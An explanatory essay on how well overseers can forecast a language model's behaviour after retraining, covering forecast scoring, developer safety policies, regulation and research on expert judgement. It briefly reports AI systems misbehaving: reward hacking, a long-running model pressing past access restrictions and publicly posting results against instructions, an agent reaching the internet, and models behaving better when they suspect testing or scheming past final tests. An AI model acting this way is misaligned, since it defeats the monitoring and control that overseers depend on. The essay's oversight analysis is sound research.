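# How well human overseers can forecast a model's behaviour after training changes

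## What has to be predicted when a model is retrained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their behaviour from training. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs resemble a set of examples or earn high scores. Developers usually retrain a model later to add skills, change its manner or fix a fault, and each time an overseer has to judge whether the changed model is safe. The overseer may work for the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor. Many oversight arrangements depend on overseers being able to predict, at least roughly, what retraining will do. Whether they can is an empirical question, but such prediction involves several different abilities, and an overseer who has one may well lack the others.

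### How developers change a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. For Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then shape it through post-training, the stage at which most of the changes that concern an overseer happen. Here, a training change means any change made to a model by further training, or any change to the data or rewards used in its training.

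Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset usually pairs prompts with good answers, and training on it makes the model more likely to give similar answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this as teaching the model to give answers in the right shape. The dataset can be small. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) changed a small model's behaviour with datasets of about 150 prompts and answers.

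OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning: it gives the model a prompt, rates the responses the model writes, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like the answer), and their relative weights shape the final behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard pipeline, in which people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on it. For mathematics and programming, developers often check answers automatically instead.

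Before a fine-tuning run, an overseer can read the answers that the model will imitate. Before a reinforcement-learning run, the overseer can read the prompts and the scoring rules, but not the responses that the training will strengthen, because the model writes those during the run.

Developers also change a model by adding or removing training data. They filter examples that look harmful, drop a dataset after finding that it caused trouble, or insert a new one in the middle of a run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer who notices a model cheating its scoring program may either fix the program and restart training from a point before the cheating began, or add new training meant to overwrite the habit. The training process that an overseer assessed may therefore differ from the one that produces the final model. OpenAI also tests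 many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, so even if overseers forecast the effect of each adjustment well, they still have to forecast the combined effect.

### Intended changes, named failures and unlisted side effects

The easiest thing to forecast is whether training will do what the developer wants, and in broad terms it often does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model's overall loss, its average error in predicting text, is predictable before training from the model's size and the amount of data, but that individual capabilities are much less predictable.

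Even intended changes are hard to predict in detail. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) used two small base models and eighteen retrained versions of them to test how well one can predict which mathematics problems, among those the base model rarely solved, will improve. Independent training runs on the same base model largely improved the same problems, so there was a pattern to predict. But the signals available beforehand, such as how often the base model and a larger model already solved a problem, accounted for only 0.30 and 0.24 of the explainable variation in the gains on the two models. The same signals accounted for 0.54 and 0.58 of the variation in final accuracy, which is considerably easier to predict because it mostly reflects what the model could already do. An overseer who correctly forecasts that the next version will refuse dangerous requests may therefore deserve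 little credit if the current version already refuses them.

Duan also found that the gains of one other model already trained from the same base predicted a new run's gains better than any of these signals. On one base model the correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.33 for the combined signals. On the other it was 0.34, compared with 0.17. However, the gains on one base model correlated at only 0.25 with the gains on the other.

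It is harder to predict whether a particular failure mode will become more common. A failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour whose rate one can measure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) specify a model, a dataset and a failure mode in each forecasting question. For example, will fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a thousand business-advice conversations make it more sycophantic? The researchers put 200 multiple-choice questions to the model twenty times each, before and after training, and count how often it picks the one bad option. Almost any retraining moves these rates a little, so they record a "yes" only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the drift they saw when they trained the same model on harmless questions and answers. This makes the forecasting question precise, but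 choosing a bad option in a quiz is only a proxy for misbehaving in a conversation.

Predicting the size of a change is harder still. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for estimating unintended changes before training. In one test, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for a behaviour, but the actual rate after training was 63.4%. The method got the direction of the change right, but an overseer who used its estimates to reject, for example, any update with a rate above 30% would have approved this one.

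The hardest behaviours to foresee are those that nobody has put on a list. They are unintended side effects of the training, and often fall outside the subject of the training data. Ye and colleagues built one dataset from everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of their datasets changed more than one behaviour, and they consider the space of possible side effects too large to check.

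The difficulty depends partly on how the question is asked. A forecaster asked about sycophancy already knows where to look. Ye and colleagues therefore give AI systems that read the data two versions of the task. In one, the system picks a behaviour from a list that contains the right answer. In the other, it writes down four candidate side effects, which a judge compares with the real one. For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest the intermediate question of whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all. Even then, forecasts can be scored only for behaviours that somebody has thought to measure.

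The ordering is rough. A dataset full of open flattery makes a rise in sycophancy easier to foresee than Duan's gains on particular problems. But the forecaster has to work out more without help at each step from the intended change to the unlisted one.

### Before training, during training and before release

Forecasts also differ in when people make them. Before training, an overseer can have access to the dataset or scoring rules, the recipe (how long to train and how strongly each example alters the model), the results of earlier runs, and the existing model, in which they can measure how often each failure mode occurs. The plan is still easy to change at this point, and no unsafe model exists yet.

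During training, overseers can also examine progress curves and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. How much these reveal depends on what one wants to know. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting programs the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and had them predict the rest. They scored skill as one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to a baseline error, the error from repeating the last observed value. The best programs scored 0.66 on loss curves, so about a third of the baseline error remained, and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. None reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. Even an accurate forecast of a reward curve covers only the behaviour that the developer is scoring, and side effects seldom appear there.

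Checkpoints can show side effects directly, though sometimes too late to help a forecaster. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on computer code with security flaws. This kind of training can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on data with a narrow flaw. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without it had already learned, on average, 93% of the intended task. One large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no misalignment at step 8 of 40, when it had almost mastered the task, but then deteriorated sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein see this pattern as good news because a developer can stop training early. It also makes forecasting harder, because an overseer who inspected DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 would have found nothing wrong even though the model had almost finished learning the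 task.

Three of the twelve models went bad in one of two runs but not the other, although the runs differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. Ye and colleagues also found that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect on a second attempt. If the same training recipe can produce either result, overseers cannot be certain of the outcome beforehand, so their forecasts should be probabilities.

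Once training is over, the developer can test the finished model. Before a ChatGPT release, OpenAI runs standard test sets, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations and small trials with real users. Anthropic runs most of the tests in its system card on the final snapshot of the model, although its judgements about catastrophic risk also draw on trends during training. Such tests measure the effects of training, and they also help the developer forecast how the model will behave once millions of people use it. The developer can sharpen that forecast with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through the unreleased model. But only forecasts made before or during the training run can show that an overseer is able to predict what training will do, because these other methods all assess a model that has already been trained.

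A model partway through training can sometimes provide more evidence than the finished model. Apollo Research argues that a tendency towards scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, might be visible midway through training but no longer visible by the end. Apollo, which plans to inspect training runs itself, is very uncertain about this and notes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice.

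### How to score a forecast

Scoring starts from the base rate, how often an outcome occurs across comparable cases. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failure mode rose in 95 of 426 cases (about 22%). Someone who always predicted no rise would be right 78% of the time without looking at any of the datasets, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

Calibration and discrimination also matter. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 30% of the updates to which they give a 30% chance of trouble will bring trouble. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measures reflect these two qualities to different degrees. In the formulas, p is the forecast probability, y is the outcome (1 if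 the event happened, 0 if it did not), and N is the number of forecasts.

- Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)². Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Both calibration and discrimination affect it.
- Brier skill score = 1 − (the forecaster's Brier score ÷ the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast). Zero means no better than the base rate, and a negative value means worse. If the base rate is b, the constant forecast scores b × (1 − b).
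- AUROC = the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. It depends on discrimination alone.
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives flagged + share of negatives cleared), given a cut-off above which a forecast counts as a warning.

Suppose an overseer forecasts whether each of five planned updates will raise sycophancy, and two of them do. The numbers are invented.

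| Update | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.182 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is 0.182 and the skill score is 1 − 0.182/0.24, or 0.24. The forecasts correctly order five of the six pairs of a positive and a negative case, all except C and B, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the overseer flags A and B. This catches one of the two harmful updates and clears two of the three harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Plain accuracy is 60%, the same as always answering "no".

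A cut-off of 0.25 would have raised balanced accuracy to 0.83, but the cut-off must be chosen before the outcomes are seen. Chen and colleagues set theirs using a separate set of cases. The best cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, where a missed warning is worse than a false alarm because it leads to training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute.

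A second overseer gives every update a probability of 0.4. Two of the five updates did go wrong, so the calibration is perfect, but the skill score is 0 and the AUROC and balanced accuracy are both 0.5. These forecasts can't help anyone choose which updates to hold back. This problem is easy to miss when the events are rare. If one update in a hundred makes a model dangerous, a forecaster who gives every update a 1% probability is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the skill score is 0.

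Forecasts can also rank updates well while giving inaccurate probabilities. Dividing all five of the first overseer's forecasts by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because their order does not change, but raises the Brier score to 0.355 and lowers the skill score to −0.48. A developer could still use the new forecasts to choose which update to inspect first, but they put the chance of trouble from the worst one at 9%.

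Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol four numerical signals about each case and asked it for probabilities. They also fed the same signals to a simple statistical formula fitted to past cases. The two ranked the cases about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.785 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.801 for the formula, but their Brier scores were 0.206 and 0.134. A constant forecast of 22.3%, the base rate in that test set, would have scored 0.173, so the formula's skill was about 0.23 and the language model's was about −0.19. GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were therefore less accurate than the base rate alone, even though it ranked the risky cases nearly as well as the best method in the study.

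## Where oversight schemes rely on developers' foresight

Developers seldom publish forecasts with probabilities, and most of the forecasts that matter to oversight are implicit in rules. For example, a rule that lets a small update skip certain tests makes sense only if small updates have small effects, and a list of tests is useful only if somebody has guessed roughly what might go wrong. Companies and regulators rely on foresight in at least four ways: to decide whether to test a change at all, to approve changes in advance, to choose what to test for, and to argue that a model is safe before people use it.

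### Deciding whether a change is large enough to test

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling catastrophic risks, required a full round of safety evaluations only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) lists two triggers. One was a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computation) in risk-relevant areas. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work to draw out the model's abilities. Opus 4.1 met neither, and under the policy "no further testing is necessary" for such a model. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's capabilities and check its own assumptions.

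The policy's writers made this forecast well before anyone trained the update. They judged that a change below a certain size would not make a model much more dangerous. This is reasonable, if rough, for capabilities, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, since Ye and colleagues gave a small model new habits with about 150 examples. The six-month trigger guards against many small updates adding up, but not against a single small update that goes wrong. If the forecast is wrong, the developer releases a more dangerous model without having checked for the danger, and finds the error only through voluntary tests, monitoring after release or the next full evaluation.

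Anthropic relied on a looser judgement for alignment, meaning roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Because of how it had built Opus 4.1, it expected the model to behave much like Opus 4, so it checked only lightly for large, unexpected shifts. An automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, based on 290 written scenarios, and Anthropic scored them on eight criteria. The forecast was largely correct. The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often. But separate tests for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task without really doing it, showed slight regressions on some measures. Although the average rate had not changed, Anthropic concluded that the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

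The forecast was good but missed something that testing found. If developers let a forecast determine how much they test, a confident expectation of "no change" also makes them less likely to discover a change. A light check can find a large shift but may miss a moderate one.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risk from its models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. How much scrutiny a model gets still depends on judgements about its capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the first version of the rewritten policy, an independent third party reviews a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very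 high bar. The thresholds have also needed revision. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, and had updated it again by August.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

Some regulators approve changes to a product before the developer makes them. In the United States, a company that sells AI-enabled medical software must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned modifications, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan,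 the company can make those modifications without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of fractures in a fixed test set.

Here the manufacturer forecasts that retraining of this kind will leave the device safe and effective, and the FDA accepts the forecast. If they are wrong, a worse device can reach patients without a new review. The tests in the protocol may catch the error first, and reports of injuries and malfunctions may catch it later. This forecast is much easier than those language model developers have to make, because a device such as a fracture detector does one job, people can count its mistakes, and it cannot develop problems like sycophancy.

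The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation do not count.

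The provider therefore gains an exemption by predicting how the system and its performance will change. If a planned update has an effect that the provider never described, the exemption would not seem to cover that effect. The provider should then have to reassess the system if the effect breaks one of the Act's requirements, but the provider has to notice the effect first. The monitoring that the Act requires after sale could reveal it.

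### Choosing what to test for

Developers choose tests according to what they expect to go wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses fixed test sets under the heading "Measuring known risks". OpenAI also uses other kinds of evidence, including monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour.

The choice of measures matters even in a broad audit. Anthropic's eight criteria for Opus 4.1 included deception, unexpected initiative and self-preservation, but none directly measured sycophancy. After reading a selection of the conversations, Anthropic judged that sycophancy was about as common as before. It would probably have noticed a large rise this way, but a small one would have been easier to miss than a small rise in deception, which had its own score.

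A more serious gap appeared in 2026, when OpenAI gave some staff access to a model it had trained to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction on what they could reach, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. They reflected an expectation about how models work that the new training had made out of date.

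OpenAI found the problem because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The new tests cover a failure OpenAI now knows about, but a later model may fail in another way.

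Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly relies on this kind of foresight. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the important ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

### Arguing that a model is safe before people use it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Anthropic's Risk Report contains such an argument, and it depends heavily on prediction. In one step, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect, and it gives four reasons. Experience with earlier Claude models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and experience with deliberately adversarial training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. The processes used to train the models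 the report covers are also somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and the results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Anthropic infers a particular model's behaviour directly from its training only in the third reason, which it states less confidently than the evidence from its track record or from testing. Together the four reasons could justify "very unlikely" if they failed independently, but they may not. A kind of misalignment that the tests cannot detect would undermine the fourth reason and part of the first, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models also depends partly on tests. If this whole step of the argument is wrong, the remaining safeguards are monitoring, restrictions on what the model can reach, and review of the code it writes. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

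In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to make such arguments even earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The company regards full safety cases as an aspiration and sees difficulty in making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a substantial concession, because an argument made before a run continues has to rely on a forecast exactly where OpenAI expects new and complex behaviour.

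In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

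OpenAI's reviews depend more on foresight as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on its forecast of the model's behaviour. Before allowing this use, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures and replays records of past coding work. A wrong forecast would affect OpenAI's own systems first. The company monitors all internal use of frontier models, and before releasing its most capable models it reviews the alerts from that use and has outside parties run tests. The alerts are an important check on the earlier review because they come from real work rather than tests.

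In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes turning similar duties into law. The legislation would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and the overall pace of frontier development. The risk assessments would depend most on developers' foresight. Auditors and embedded evaluators could catch mistakes in them, provided they do not simply adopt the developer's view of what might go wrong. Speed limits would help even if predictions about a model were wrong, because slower development leaves more time to observe it.

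### Arrangements that need less foresight

A developer can also release a model in stages, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. Nobody had to predict the particular failure, but somebody had to judge that any harm in the first stage would be tolerable and that the monitoring would show it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a more cautious version of this approach, in which Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

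Rolling a model back to an earlier version works only for harm that can be undone. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the long-running model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it also posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but several contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm, but a leaked password or a working cyberattack would have spread just as easily.

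Rollback also takes time. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research agents gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must still recognise that the behaviour is a reason to give the order.

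Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessments of training runs would add evidence from earlier in the process. In the lightest form, the assessor tests checkpoints, either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by querying the checkpoints directly and following up on anything odd. In a data inspection, the assessor examines the fine-tuning datasets, the scoring rules and the responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which do not exist before the run. The assessor can also see which responses earned high scores. In a process review, the developer shares a record of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about them.

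Apollo Research argues for these assessments only as a way to detect scheming. A scheming model could pass every final test if it chose well when to misbehave and people could not follow its reasoning well enough to predict how it would act in other circumstances. If either condition fails, tests of the finished model can expose it. The argument does not easily extend to sycophancy or needless apology, which a model would normally have no reason to hide.

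Process reviews address a different problem. If a developer notices alarming reasoning, training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning may be sensible once, but doing so every time may eventually remove the warning sign without fixing the cause. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

The assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, but they would give outsiders access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. For a first trial, Apollo suggests choosing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the data used between them. This would also help link a particular batch of data to a change in behaviour.

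Outsiders have begun to get some access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

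### Whether testing every version makes foresight unnecessary

Developers who test every version of a model still need forecasts, because tests cover only the behaviours someone thought to check. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its long-running model, finding that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations. For behaviours that are tested, such as how often a model cheats, a measurement is better evidence than a prediction, and the Opus 4.1 regressions show that testing can correct a reasonable expectation.

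Testing removes some of the need for foresight. An overseer can catch a side effect without predicting that a particular dataset will cause it, as long as they consider the behaviour worth checking. A developer can, for example, check for sycophancy after every update without any theory of what produces it. Some tests are also more open than a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's auditor improvises within its scenarios, and replaying past conversations can expose behaviour that nobody had in mind.

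Testing every version of a model reduces the foresight that oversight needs, but designing the tests still takes some. People write the scenarios and decide what to score, and past conversations contain only what users have asked of earlier models. The tests can also become less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will make the results look too good. Anthropic saw slightly more signs of this suspicion in Opus 4.1.

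A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates a year, counting small ones, and 10% of them have a serious side effect. A forecaster who reads the plans warns of half of these and raises a false alarm for 20% of the harmless updates. A test catches 60% of serious side effects on average.

If the developer tests only the updates that the forecaster flags, it runs 23 tests, on 5 harmful updates and 18 harmless ones. The tests catch 60% of the harmful updates, or 3 of the 5, so the developer misses 7 of the 10 serious side effects. If it tests all 100 updates, it catches 6 and misses 4. In this example, testing only the flagged updates means running 77 fewer tests and missing three more harmful updates a year.

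The developer could also test every update and hold back all those the forecaster flags. Holding back the flagged updates would stop 5 harmful ones, and the tests would catch 3 of the other 5, leaving 2. This assumes that the tests work equally well whether or not the forecaster expected the side effect. They will work less well on unexpected side effects if people design the tests around the ones they expect. Suppose instead that the tests catch 90% of the foreseen side effects and 30% of the unforeseen ones, which still averages 60%.

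| Arrangement | Missed if tests catch 60% of both kinds | Missed if tests catch 90% of foreseen and 30% of unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Test only flagged updates | 7 | 5.5 |
| Test every update | 4 | 4 |
| Test every update and hold back flagged ones | 2 | 3.5 |

If B is the number of harmful updates, h the hit rate, and f and u the detection rates for foreseen and unforeseen side effects, then a developer who tests everything misses B × [h × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × (1 − u)] harmful updates. In the right-hand column, the forecaster and the tests mostly miss the same side effects, so adding the forecaster's warnings to universal testing prevents only half a harmful update a year, compared with two in the middle column.

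A developer could reduce the number of serious side effects that testing misses in two ways. If the hit rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the better forecasts guided the tests, universal testing would miss 2.2 a year instead of 4. If the forecasts stayed the same but more open-ended testing raised the detection rate for unforeseen side effects from 30% to 60%, it would miss 2.5. The developer could combine either change with staged release. If monitoring during limited use revealed half of the side effects that testing missed, only 1.1 or 1.25 a year would reach general release, although the first users would still be exposed to all 2.2 or 2.5.

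## When expert prediction is accurate and when it is overconfident

That calculation used an invented figure, that the forecaster foresaw half of all serious side effects. Research on other professions gives some idea of what is realistic. Psychologists and economists have compared the forecasts of doctors, political analysts, weather forecasters and many others with what happened. Some of these experts forecast very well, while others do worse than a rule anyone could apply in a minute but are not noticeably less confident.

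### The conditions for skilled judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give an influential account of when expert prediction is accurate and when it is overconfident. Much of Kahneman's earlier work showed how judgement goes wrong, while much of Klein's showed how well experienced professionals decide. They expected to disagree, but when they compared their two research traditions, they found that they agreed on most of the important points.

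Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues investigated how fire commanders choose a plan under time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and looked for another only if they could not fix it. This worked because they had learned, over more than a decade of fighting fires, to recognise what they were facing. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but interviews about particular cases revealed a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

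Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, look for systematic mistakes. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do in training and in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt the same sense of insight with the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

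Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from similar situations. This requires a high-validity environment, where observable cues have a stable relation to what follows, and enough practice there with quick, unambiguous feedback. There are usually signs before a burning building collapses, and the fire commander soon learns whether it did. A stock trader also gets quick feedback but can learn little from it, because the price already reflects useful public information. An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a good player can identify favourable bets and still lose many hands.

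You can't tell from an expert's confidence whether these conditions hold. People cannot tell whether their own intuition comes from long experience or a mental shortcut, and their confidence often depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. Several weak facts that repeat the same point can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone relying on an expert to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

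The same person may meet the conditions for one task but not for another. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it typical. It helps explain overconfidence, because professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions may be just as confident about long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous. Similarly, a researcher could be excellent at training a model to do its intended task but have no special skill at predicting the side effects of that training.

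People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) develops a distinction between kind and wicked environments that Hogarth introduced in 2001. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful and accurate, and the cases people learn from resemble the ones they later have to judge, whereas feedback in a wicked environment is missing or misleading. The paper's example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients by not washing his hands in between.

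Hogarth and his colleagues also describe less dramatic cases, using the example of a manager who hires people based on a test. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so cannot learn whether they should have been rejected. If the strongest applicants stop applying, lessons from earlier years no longer apply. If the company gives new employees excellent mentors, they may do well regardless of what the test measured. More experience does little to correct such errors, whereas random noise tends to average out over many cases.

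Validity and kindness are therefore separate. An environment can contain good cues that people never learn because they see only some of the outcomes.

### Political analysts, clinicians and weather forecasters

The best-known test of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, published as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of states and the growth of emerging markets (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The project ran for almost twenty years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

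The experts were barely more accurate than a forecaster who gave each outcome a one-third chance. They did much better than a group of undergraduates. They were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it. Simple extrapolations from the recent past were more accurate than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models were more accurate by a wide margin. Experts who drew on many partial explanations did better than those who applied one big theory to everything.

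The comparison with chance is somewhat unfair to the experts, because Tetlock asked hard questions and left out absurd answers that any expert would have rejected. The experts also had little reason to try hard, since he had promised them anonymity and offered no prize. The comparison with extrapolation is more damaging, because the experts could have extrapolated too. Kahneman and Klein mostly blame the environment and regard long-term political forecasting as impossible. But on shorter-term questions, practised forecasters in a later tournament were about as well calibrated as weather forecasters.

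More data does not necessarily make expert forecasts more accurate. UCLA Anderson Review describes two contests in 2020 and 2021 in which academics forecast twelve social trends, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, month by month for a year. The organisers gave every team three years of past data, but on average the academics were no more accurate than simple statistical models.

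Researchers in medicine and psychology have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies. The formulas predicted better than the clinicians in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies, on outcomes including throat infections, length of psychiatric hospitalisation and success at college. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the clinician in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65.

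Experts predict less accurately than they could partly because they apply their own knowledge inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's eleven scales, then used those weights as a formula. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time.

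Kahneman and Klein add that these results come mostly from noisy settings where even the formulas were often wrong. A formula also needs a measurable outcome, a set of similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. People with enough practice usually find a strong, simple cue if one exists.

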